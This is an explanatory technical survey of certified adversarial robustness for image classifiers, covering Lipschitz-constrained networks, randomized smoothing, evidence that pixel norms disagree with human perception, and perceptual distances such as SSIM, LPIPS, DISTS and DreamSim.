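# Perceptual distance metrics for certified robustness in computer vision, and their use in Lipschitz-constrained training

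## Certificates, Lipschitz bounds and the choice of distance

A robustness certificate for an image classifier is a proof, computed for one image, that the classifier gives the same answer for every other image within a stated distance. Researchers developed certificates because neural networks that label photographs accurately can still fail on copies whose changes nobody can see. The proof depends on how the distance between two images is measured. Nearly all published certificates use a pixel norm, which compares images one pixel at a time and matches human judgements of similarity poorly. A perceptual distance is designed to agree with those judgements. Certifying a classifier under a perceptual distance requires knowing how strongly the classifier's output reacts to a change of a given perceptual size. Engineers usually use the Lipschitz constant for this, which is the largest factor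 by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with bounded Lipschitz constants, trace the subject to two groups. Biggio and colleagues treated evading a classifier as a minimization problem, and Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples".

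The most common defence is adversarial training, which searches for adversarial examples during training and trains the network on them. This makes attacks harder but does not prove that the network is robust, because an attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed robust.

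A robustness proof has to specify a threat model, which is the set of changes to an input that an attacker may make. For images, the threat model is usually a ball containing every image within some radius of the original in a pixel norm. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared differences in pixel values, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute difference. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 radius of 1 lets an attacker change one value by the full 255 brightness levels. Cohen and colleagues calculate that the same radius allows an attacker to change ten values by 80 levels each, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8.

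Both norms give a metric, a distance that is never negative, is the same in both directions, is zero only between identical images, and obeys the triangle inequality (going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly). A pseudometric meets the same conditions, except that it may be zero between different images. The difference in average brightness is a pseudometric, because two different photographs can have the same average. A distance computed from a network's features can also be zero between different images, if the network maps them to the same features.

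### Robust and certifiable

Brau and colleagues distinguish robustness from certifiability, two properties that people often conflate. A classifier is robust at an image, up to size ε, if every image within distance ε gets the same label. It is certifiable if a program can prove this by computation on the deployed model. Either property can exist without the other. A network trained on heavily altered images may resist every known attack without there being any way to prove that it is robust. A linear classifier is trivially certifiable because a formula gives the distance from any input to its decision boundary, but the proven radii are tiny if the inputs are close to that boundary.

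The certified radius is the distance up to which a certificate holds. It is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. An image can have a small certified radius even when no adversarial example is nearby, because the method may fail to prove a larger one. Checking exactly whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius is NP-complete for ordinary networks with ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero), so practical methods use more conservative approximations that need less computation.

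A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. A network that confidently classifies a cat as a truck can have a valid certificate for "truck". Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. The true robust accuracy at that radius is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under any particular attack.

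### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

Let F be the function that turns an image x into a vector of scores, one per class. The classifier answers with the highest-scoring class, and the margin M is that class's score minus the runner-up's. Suppose F has Lipschitz constant L, with L2 as the distance on both images and scores. Then for any change δ to the image,

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.

Pick any rival class. Let a be the amount by which δ changes the winner's score and b the amount by which it changes the rival's. Both are entries of the vector F(x + δ) − F(x), so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². The winner's lead over the rival shrinks by at most |a| + |b|. For a fixed a² + b², that sum is largest when the two scores move by equal amounts in opposite directions, and it then equals √2 · √(a² + b²). The lead therefore shrinks by at most √2 L‖δ‖. It was at least M to begin with, so no rival can overtake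 while √2 L‖δ‖ < M, which gives

certified radius = M / (√2 L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this bound in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and used it to certify networks much larger than earlier methods could handle. The systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the theorem for general p-norms. Brau and colleagues' version replaces √2 with the q-th root of 2, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so a certificate in L∞ divides the margin by 2L.

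An image with a margin of 0.4 on a network with L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.4 / 1.414 = 0.283. Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report certified accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (0.141, 0.282 and 0.424). If the predicted label is correct, this image counts as certified at the first radius and, narrowly, at the second, but not at the third.

Multiplying every score by ten raises the margin to 4 and L to 10, but the radius doesn't change. So a large margin can't certify a radius unless the Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues show this on an image from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. A standard network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 at that image, but the margin fell to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

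### Building and training a 1-Lipschitz network

Almost any feed-forward network without attention layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, but it is difficult to find a useful upper bound on it. Composing two functions with constants L₁ and L₂ gives a function with constant at most L₁ · L₂, so the product of the layers' constants bounds the constant of the whole network. For a network trained in the ordinary way, this product is far too large, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next one stretches most. In an unregularized network that Tsuzuku and colleagues examined, the bound was about 40 times larger than their estimate of the true constant, which would make every certified radius about 40 times smaller than that estimate would allow.

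The standard remedy is to hold each layer's Lipschitz constant to 1. The product of these constants is then at most 1 at any depth, so the network is 1-Lipschitz.

For a linear layer, which computes Wx + b, the constant is the spectral norm of W: its largest singular value, or the greatest factor by which W lengthens any vector. Dividing W by its spectral norm would satisfy the constraint, but all the other directions may then shrink, and the shrinkage compounds from layer to layer until the margins are small too. Designers prefer orthogonal matrices, which preserve every length exactly. One way to get them is to let the optimizer adjust an unconstrained square matrix θ and to use

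W = exp(A), where A = θ − θᵀ

as the layer's actual weights. Here exp is the matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 and so on. Transposing A flips its sign, so WᵀW = exp(−A) exp(A) = I, and W is orthogonal whatever values θ takes. In two dimensions A has zeros on its diagonal and −t and t off it, and W is the rotation by angle t. Gradient descent can change t as it likes and never leaves the set of rotations.

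Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, drop the free matrix θ and update the orthogonal weights directly. Each training step multiplies the current matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix (one whose transpose is its negative). Because the steps are small, a few terms of the power series approximate the exponential well enough, and once per pass through the data the method replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one. Convolutions, the layers that combine neighbouring pixels, need separate treatment. The paper proves that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all L2 distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the picture and perhaps flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one pixel and uses orthogonal matrices for the mixing.

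The ReLU activation function is 1-Lipschitz, but it discards negative values and so loses some of the length that the orthogonal layers preserved. Many designs instead use MinMax, which sorts pairs of values. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its usual form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified through its Lipschitz constant at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

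A 1-Lipschitz network trained with an ordinary loss can still have margins close to zero, in which case its certificates are correct but too small to be useful. Training with a margin loss addresses this. The simplest is the hinge loss, max(0, √2 L ε − M), where M now stands for the correct class's lead over its closest rival. It penalizes every training image whose lead is too small for a certificate at radius ε. For ε = 0.283 and L = 1, the required lead is 0.4. Tsuzuku and colleagues get a similar effect by adding √2 L ε to every score except the correct one during training, so the correct class must lead by more than that amount to rank first. As ε grows, the best available solution drifts towards a constant function, which is perfectly stable but gives every image the same scores.

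The software can also invalidate the guarantee. Power iteration, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early understates L and inflates every certified radius. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code of one well-known certifier. In one demonstration, a model had certificates at radius 1.58 for 98.42% of the test images in the MNIST handwritten-digit dataset, even though attacks found adversarial examples inside that radius.

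### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and returns the majority answer, without changing the network. Cohen and colleagues proved that this answer is constant within an L2 radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that a noisy copy falls in the top class and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. This too is a Lipschitz certificate. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li and colleagues, 2019) showed that averaging any function with values between 0 and 1 over the noise, then applying Φ⁻¹, gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1/σ. The difference between two such scores has constant at most 2/σ,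 and dividing the gap between the top two scores by 2/σ gives the radius above. The certifier cannot compute p₁ and p₂ exactly for a neural network and has to estimate them by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, typically 99.9%. Sampling is also slow. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) needed about 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for standard smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network needs a single pass.

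### How far L2 certification has come

1-Lipschitz networks and smoothing still lead the field for L2, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026). LipNeXt has the best recent results among 1-Lipschitz networks. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the highest figures for smoothing. Its method cleans each noisy copy of the image with a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise) before classifying it, and trains the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes.

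| Source | Method | Test set | Certified accuracy (L2 radius) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues | 1-Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | 81.7% (0.141), 68.6% (0.282), 55.8% (0.424) |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | smoothing | CIFAR-10, 500 images | 69.6% (0.25), 62.8% (0.5), 54.6% (0.75), 46.6% (1.0) |
| Hu and colleagues | 1-Lipschitz, one model per radius | ImageNet | 41.2% (0.141), 22.4% (1.0) |
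| Sun and colleagues, fixed-noise baseline | smoothing | ImageNet | 64.4% (0.5), 52.4% (1.0) |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | smoothing | ImageNet, 100 images | 74% (0.5), 64% (1.0) |

On CIFAR-10 the two approaches perform about equally at radii near 0.25, and smoothing does better at larger radii. On ImageNet smoothing scores much higher, at 64% against 22.4%. The 64% was measured on 100 images, so it has a sampling error of about nine points either way, but the gap is much wider than that. Adding more noise lets smoothing certify larger radii but lowers its accuracy at small ones. The fixed-noise baseline in the table, with σ = 0.5, certifies nothing at radius 2.

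Both families have improved considerably. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. Among 1-Lipschitz networks, a 2021 design listed in the LipNeXt paper reached 46.4% on CIFAR-10 at 72/255, compared with 68.6% now. Much of that gain came from data. When Hu and colleagues added images generated by a diffusion model to the training set, their 256-million-parameter network rose from 58.8% to 68.0% at 72/255, and doubling the network's size then added only 0.6 points. This fits with Prach's finding in *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks* (2025) that the amount of training data is a key limit on what current methods achieve.

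The radii are small. An L2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about two thirds of a brightness level on the 0-to-255 scale. An L2 change of 1, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 ImageNet photograph, moves each value by about the same amount.

### Any distance is allowed

Brau and colleagues define robustness in an arbitrary metric space, so a certificate need not use a pixel distance. In the derivation of the radius, the distance between images enters only in the first inequality. The √2 comes from using L2 on the scores, so it stays the same when ‖δ‖ is replaced with another distance d between the two images. If F is L-Lipschitz with respect to d, then M / (√2 L) is a certified radius in d. Abad Rocamora and colleagues have taken a similar approach to certifying text classifiers, using an extension of the Levenshtein distance, so the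 radius is a number of edits.

Most work on image classifiers still uses L2. Tsuzuku and colleagues chose it as one of the most common measures. Gaussian smoothing leads to L2 because, as Cohen and colleagues proved, the vote shares alone can certify an L2 ball and nothing larger. Prach's reason for using L2 is that a small enough bound keeps an attacker from changing what a person would call the image. It is therefore sensible to require a constant prediction inside the ball. However, the ball excludes all changes that people would hardly notice but that are large in a pixel norm. The definition of a certificate would allow a distance whose ball includes them.

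## Where pixel norms disagree with human judgement

Besides leaving out changes that people would hardly notice, a ball in a pixel norm can contain images that people would label differently. A certificate may then cover changes that ought to alter the classifier's prediction.

### Images that look alike but lie far apart

If a greyscale checkerboard of 32 by 32 pixels, with squares one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. Most people would call the two boards the same picture, but all 1,024 values change by 1, so the L2 distance is √1,024 = 32, the largest possible between two greyscale images of that size. That is roughly 227 times a commonly certified radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

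The board is an extreme case, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually differ much less. The distances are still large. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give two 32-by-32 colour pictures that Engstrom and colleagues had slightly shifted and rotated. A network then took the dog for a cat and the horse for a truck. Each picture had moved at least 15.83 in L2, out of a possible 55.43. (Certificates for shifts and rotations, the subject of a later section, avoid this problem by measuring the movement itself.)

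Pixel norms also disagree with human judgement when nothing in the picture moves. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had participants step through stronger and stronger versions of an alteration to a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, and stop when it looked just noticeably different from the original. The analysis kept the 42 of 68 participants who passed every attention check. If people judged by L2, they would stop at the same distance whatever the alteration. For the macaw, the median stopping distance was about 4.1 for noise from an adversarial attack and about 17.3 for a change that moved every value towards mid-grey by the same amount (with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1). A radius of 4.1 therefore excludes losses of contrast that most participants could not see, while a radius of 17.3 includes noise that most of them had noticed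 at much smaller distances.

Choosing another pixel norm does not help. Sen and colleagues also changed 288 red values in the cat photograph by the same amount, either scattering them at random or grouping them around the eyes. Both changes have the same size under every Lp norm, but the median participant noticed the one around the eyes at 37 brightness levels and the scattered one at 62. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) explains that the norm treats all pixels alike, although those that form edges or salient regions matter more to people. The study used only three photographs, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that some Lp norm fits all images. More elaborate measures aren't necessarily better, though. Of all the measures Sen and colleagues tried, including features from a deep network, the L3 norm came closest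 to the human data.

### Images that differ in meaning but lie close together

Turning a 4-by-4 patch of a black greyscale image white changes sixteen values by 1, so the L2 distance is √16 = 4. The patch is plainly visible, yet this distance is an eighth of the shifted checkerboard's, so L2 ranks the two changes in the opposite order to human judgement.

A mark of about that size can change what an image shows. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a set of slides, Goodfellow (2018) lists a handwritten 7 and a handwritten 9 from MNIST that are only 3.21 apart, and notes that digits of different classes can be closer in L2 than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. The same can happen in photographs at larger distances. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) replaces a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph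 with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at 22, although random noise of the same size was imperceptible.

Sharif and colleagues measured how often people's answers change when an image is altered by a fixed distance. They recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 images, choosing from ten labels for each image. One group saw unaltered images. A second saw adversarial examples that were not meant to mislead people, and a third saw images that were altered by about the same amount but were meant to mislead people. For images of digits, a member of the team made the misleading versions by hand in a photo editor. For CIFAR-10, the attack algorithm raised the structural similarity index, a standard measure of image quality, for one of the altered groups and lowered it for the other.

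| Test set and norm | Size of change | Human accuracy, unaltered | Ordinary attack | Attack meant to mislead people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, L0 (share of pixels changed) | 4–5% on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

At an L2 distance of 6, some alterations hardly affect people's answers and others cause them to get 43% wrong. But 6 is a very large radius, about 42 times 36/255 and enough to change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 28 brightness levels. Sharif and colleagues chose it because they found no accepted limit in the literature, and they acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds. The study is strong evidence that L2 is a poor measure of similarity, but it isn't evidence that the balls certified today contain images that people would relabel.

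### When a larger certified radius is an error

A larger certified radius is an improvement only until the certified ball reaches an image that people would put in another class. If the certified radius at x is larger than ε*(x), the distance from x to the nearest such image, the certificate proves that the classifier gives that image the same label as x and is therefore wrong about it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call this an invariance-based adversarial example, meaning one where the true label changes but the model's answer stays the same.

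The checkerboard example shows that there may be no suitable radius. If a classifier has to separate clean boards from boards with a 4-by-4 patch painted white, the painting changes only the eight black pixels in the patch, so the painted board is √8 ≈ 2.83 from the clean one. The shifted board is still clean, but it is 32 away. A certificate that covers the shift therefore needs a radius of 32, and a ball of that size contains every 32-by-32 greyscale image, so the classifier would have to label them all "clean".

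Real data impose similar limits. If a classifier labels two images of different classes correctly, their certified balls cannot overlap, because an image in the overlap would need both labels. For Goodfellow's 7 and 9, the two radii can add up to at most 3.21, so at least one must be about 1.6 or less. MNIST certificates at a radius of 1.58, like those in the demonstration of flawed certifiers, are close to that limit.

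Tramèr and colleagues found a certified model on MNIST whose L∞ radius of 0.4 was large enough to allow changes to the digit people see. This radius lets an attacker change every pixel by up to 102 brightness levels. An automated search built altered digits from the nearest images of other classes, after small shifts and rotations. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an editor that enforced the radius. Forty people labelled these images mixed with untouched digits, and an alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. The automated search succeeded in 37% of cases and the hand-made changes in 88%.

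The model by Zhang and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. On the automated examples, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the new human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof was correct, but the assumption that no change within this radius turns one digit into another was wrong.

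Robust training made excessive invariance worse. On images altered within a radius of 0.3 and relabelled by people, an ordinary network agreed with the new labels 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. Even training at radii below 0.1 left networks more vulnerable to these larger changes than undefended networks were.

A better distance can reduce the conflict, but removing it is much harder. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, since giving a new image the label of its nearest labelled neighbour would then always be correct. A perceptual distance only measures how alike images look, and two dogs in different poses may look less alike than a dog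 and a wolf in the same pose. It can still fit more of the invisible changes inside a ball around an image that contains no images of other classes.

### Robustness, security and human categories

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. Their central objection, which applies to every distance, is that a certificate can be valid for a wrong label. An image that an attacker altered before it reached the model can therefore have its own valid certificate. Certificates can also guide an attacker by revealing where adversarial examples cannot be, so Cullen and colleagues want only trusted users to see them. They warn of "security theater" if people hear "guarantee" and drop other protections.

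Some of Cullen and colleagues' objections concern the distance itself. Certificates in a pixel norm are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts, and an attacker can switch to a different norm. For example, on CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 36/255 rules out an L∞ attack only up to about two thirds of a brightness level, while the usual L∞ benchmark allows eight. A radius alone is also hard to interpret, since an L2 radius of 2 around an image might include all the other images in one dataset and none in another. A perceptual distance could help with these problems, but it would not distinguish an attacked image from a clean one. Cullen and colleagues accept that any certificate improves security somewhat, but argue that the harm from misplaced confidence is likely to be greater. That is a prediction about users, and they themselves call for research on how the presentation of certificates shapes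 users' expectations.

A robust model does not necessarily divide images into classes as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four leading robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, for example one answering "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgements per picture. Each classifier agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to test it. A person's choice matched the majority view of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

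The four scores average about 50% partly by design, because when two models give opposite answers, a person must agree with exactly one of them. It is more informative that no model did clearly better than the others. A fairer measure of the gap comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among those 17, accuracy under attack did not correlate significantly with agreement with people. All the models were built for an L∞ radius of 4/255. Robustness inside such small balls leaves most of the boundary between classes undetermined, and the generated pictures were not confined to such balls around real photographs. Reznik and colleagues therefore do not claim that the models failed at what their training demanded.

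### How far the case for L2 reaches

Prach defends the Euclidean norm as "the simplest meaningful problem in robust classification" that researchers still struggle to solve, and expects many of the lessons to carry over to other kinds of change. The first claim is hard to dispute, since the best 1-Lipschitz network Prach could cite in March 2025 had a certified accuracy of 78.1% on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt has since reached 81.7% at a radius of 0.141, where people would have almost no trouble classifying the images.

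Prach removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, which left about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network reached 85% accuracy on what remained, but a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified accuracy of only 9%, because the differences useful for classification were too small in L2. A distance that gave the remaining directions more weight would enlarge these differences, and a robust classifier might then use them.

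The second argument for L2 is that a small ball around an image rarely contains images with a different label. This seems to hold at a radius of 36/255, where an attacker who spreads the whole perturbation evenly over a 4-by-4 greyscale patch can change each pixel by only nine brightness levels. On ImageNet, the pineapple and strawberry examples needed distances of about 20 to change the label, while certified radii are around 1.

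However, the margin of safety is smaller than those examples suggest. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) had people label CIFAR-10 images attacked within the standard L∞ radius of 8/255. They estimate that human accuracy levels off near 90%, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. Such an attack can move an image by up to 1.74 in L2, which is about 12 times 36/255 but less than twice the radius of 1.0 at which smoothing now certifies CIFAR-10 images. The study was small, and it attacked a highly robust network. Attacking such a network tends to produce changes that also mislead people. The paper also cites work by Gaziv and colleagues in which small L2 changes of this kind fooled people on ImageNet photographs.

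A shared norm also makes results comparable. Prach trained networks with seven types of 1-Lipschitz layer for the same 24 hours on CIFAR-10, and the best network of each type had a certified accuracy between 61.1% and 66.3%. Differences that small would mean nothing if each method used its own distance. But any agreed distance could provide a common benchmark. Sen and colleagues surveyed 27 highly cited papers that used pixel norms and found that half had adopted them because other papers did.

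So L2 remains reasonable for testing methods of building certified networks, but larger L2 radii won't protect against all the changes that people overlook. The slightly moved dog and horse were at an L2 distance of at least 112 times 36/255 from their originals. An L2 ball large enough to include them would extend far past the distances at which people start to change their answers.

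## The proposed perceptual distances and how well they match people

A perceptual distance should be small between the original checkerboard and the shifted one, and larger between the original and the board with a painted patch. The proposed distances range from reweighted pixel norms, which take a line or two of code, to comparisons of features from several large neural networks.

### Weighted pixel differences

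The simplest proposals keep the L2 norm but first multiply the difference between the two images by a fixed matrix W:

d(x, y) = ‖W(x − y)‖.

If W works on spatial frequencies, it splits the difference into coarse and fine striped patterns and shrinks the patterns that people see poorly. W can also separate brightness from colour and give colour less weight, because people see fine detail less sharply in colour than in brightness. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment*, trace perceptual measures of image quality back to work by Mannos and Sakrison in the 1970s.

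Shifting the checkerboard changes only the finest pattern a grid of pixels can hold. If W multiplies that pattern by 0.05 and leaves the rest unchanged, the shifted board is 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 from the original. The board with the 4-by-4 white patch stays about 2.8 away, because the patch changes very little of that pattern. A certificate with a radius of 2 could cover the shift without covering the patch, which no L2 certificate can do.

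Human perception is harder to match on photographs. The distance depends only on x − y, so the same noise gives the same distance on a plain sky as on grass, where people hardly notice it. Shifting a photograph also moves its edges, which alters both coarse and fine patterns. A matrix that gave the shift a small distance would also reduce the distance for visible changes in those patterns.

### SSIM and its multi-scale form

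The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Zhou Wang, Alan Bovik and two colleagues published in 2004, compares statistics of small windows, usually 11 pixels wide. Let μx and μy be the mean brightness of a window in the two images, σx² and σy² the variances, and σxy the covariance, which is high when the same pixels are bright in both. Then

SSIM = [(2μxμy + c₁) / (μx² + μy² + c₁)] · [(2σxy + c₂) / (σx² + σy² + c₂)].

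The small constants, usually c₁ = 0.0001 and c₂ = 0.0009 for pixel values from 0 to 1, prevent division by zero. The SSIM of two images is the average of this result over all windows. Identical images score 1, the lowest possible score is close to −1, and 1 − SSIM serves as a distance.

Because of the variances in the denominator, a change counts for less where the picture is already busy, an effect that no fixed matrix W can reproduce. Adding noise with a variance of 0.001 to a nearly flat window with the same variance lowers the second factor to 0.74. In a busy window with a variance of 0.05, the same noise lowers it only to 0.99.

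But SSIM also shares some of L2's flaws. In the busy window, SSIM is about 0.995 whether the contrast is reduced by 10% or noise of the same L2 size is added, although Sen and colleagues' participants noticed noise in the macaw photograph at a much smaller L2 distance than a loss of contrast. SSIM does even worse on the shifted checkerboard. The shift hardly changes the means and variances, but it puts every bright pixel over a dark one, so the covariance goes from 0.25 to −0.25 and SSIM falls to almost −1.

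Multi-scale SSIM (MS-SSIM) repeats the comparison on smaller and smaller copies of the two images, raises each result to a power that sets its influence, and multiplies them together. Its designers chose the powers by testing people on artificial images. At half size, both checkerboards turn into the same plain grey and match perfectly, but the full-size comparison still lowers their overall score.

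### How researchers collect human judgements

People struggle to put consistent numbers on similarity, so most studies use comparisons. In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) task, a participant looks at a reference image and two altered versions and picks the version closer to the reference.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) used this task to build BAPPS, a dataset of 64-by-64-pixel patches with about 484,000 human choices. They altered patches with 20 operations such as blur, noise, small shifts and JPEG compression, with 308 combinations of these, and with 96 neural networks that left artefacts typical of such networks. They included the output of real programs that enlarge, colour or deblur pictures or interpolate video frames. Online workers spent about three seconds on each choice. Each training triplet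 got two votes and each test triplet got five.

The 2AFC score gives a distance partial credit when people disagree. If four of five people chose the first patch, a distance that ranks that patch closer scores 0.8, and one that ranks the other closer scores 0.2. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

Zhang and colleagues put a typical person's score at 73.9%, calculated as p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of votes for one patch. With five votes, the formula compares a vote with itself one time in five, so it overstates agreement and would average 60% even if everyone voted by coin toss. Without those self-comparisons, two different people agree about 67% of the time ((0.739 − 0.2) / 0.8). A distance can score higher than that if it always matches the majority.

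A participant in a 2AFC test can choose whether to judge similarity by, for example, colour or shape. Tests of just noticeable differences avoid this because their question has a correct answer. For BAPPS, people looked at one patch for one second, then at another after a quarter-second gap, and said whether the two were the same. Three people judged each of 9,600 pairs. A good distance is smallest for the pairs that people most often mistake for identical. Across the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, results on the two tasks correlated at 0.928, so the 2AFC choices seem to reflect more than personal taste.

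BAPPS mostly concerns texture, colour and sharpness. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir et al., 2023) introduced the NIGHTS dataset to study differences in pose, layout and shape. Stable Diffusion generated 100,000 image triplets, each from a single prompt such as "An image of a" followed by a category. Over ten rounds of voting, the researchers discarded every triplet on which anyone disagreed and kept the 20,019 that had at least six unanimous votes. A perfect score on NIGHTS is therefore 100%, but the test leaves out about four fifths of the original triplets.

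### Distances computed from network features

The features a network computes from an image x form a vector φ(x), called an embedding. The Euclidean distance between two embeddings is called an embedding distance, written d_φ. Most recent proposals are embedding distances or close variants of them.

**LPIPS.** Zhang and colleagues' own distance, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, passes both images through a network trained to classify photographs, usually AlexNet or VGG, and compares the activations at five layers. At each position in a layer, the activations of all channels form a vector. LPIPS scales that vector to length 1, subtracts the corresponding vector from the other image, multiplies each channel by a weight, and sums the squares. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers:

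LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,𝓌 ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₕ𝓌(x) − aₗₕ𝓌(y))‖².

Here a is the scaled vector at row h and column 𝓌 of layer l, Hₗ and Wₗ are the layer's height and width, wₗ holds the channel weights, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. With two channels and weights of 1, the activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so the distance between them is zero. Only the proportions between channels matter, not their overall strength. The activations (4, 3) become (0.8, 0.6), so comparing them with (3, 4) adds 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

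The standard version keeps the network fixed and learns only the feature weights from BAPPS. With AlexNet, there are 1,152 of these weights. Training keeps them from going negative, so a larger difference in a feature can never reduce the distance between two images. About half end up at zero, including nearly 80% of those in the first layer.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses a variant of LPIPS that sets every weight to 1 and takes the square root of the sum. This makes LPIPS an embedding distance, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖, where φ(x) lists all the scaled activations, each divided by √(HₗWₗ). The square root doesn't change which of two patches is closer, so the 2AFC score stays the same. But it turns a value of 0.25 into 0.5, so the meaning of a quoted radius depends on whether the root was taken. The square root also affects whether the triangle inequality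 holds.

**DISTS.** Replacing one patch of grass with another from the same lawn changes nearly every pixel, yet people barely notice. Ding and colleagues designed DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity) to tolerate this. It uses 1,475 maps: the image's three colour channels and the 1,472 feature maps of five VGG layers. For each map it computes two numbers with the same form as the factors of SSIM, but over the whole map instead of small windows:

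l = (2μxμy + c₁) / (μx² + μy² + c₁),  s = (2σxy + c₂) / (σx² + σy² + c₂),

DISTS(x, y) = 1 − Σ (αl + βs).

The term l compares the average strength of a feature, which Ding and colleagues found is enough to capture the look of many textures. The term s compares where the feature occurs. Each feature map has its own weights, α and β, and all the weights add up to 1. Training fitted them to human quality ratings of 81 photographs, each distorted in 25 ways at five strengths, while keeping the distance small between patches cut from the same texture.

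**DreamSim.** Fu and colleagues join the embeddings from three image models. DINO learned from images without labels, CLIP learned to match images with captions, and OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP. If f(x) is the combined vector, then

DreamSim(x, y) = 1 − cos(f(x), f(y)),

which is 0 when the two vectors point the same way. Unlike LPIPS, it compares one vector for the whole image rather than one for each position. Training on NIGHTS adjusts a small set of added parameters, about 0.67% of each model's total, with the loss max(0, 0.05 − g), where g is how much closer the distance places the version that people preferred. If the preferred version is at 0.28 and the other at 0.30, then g is 0.02 and the loss is 0.03, so training still pushes the two apart. The resulting distance depends more on the foreground than on the background, but it also responds to colour and layout.

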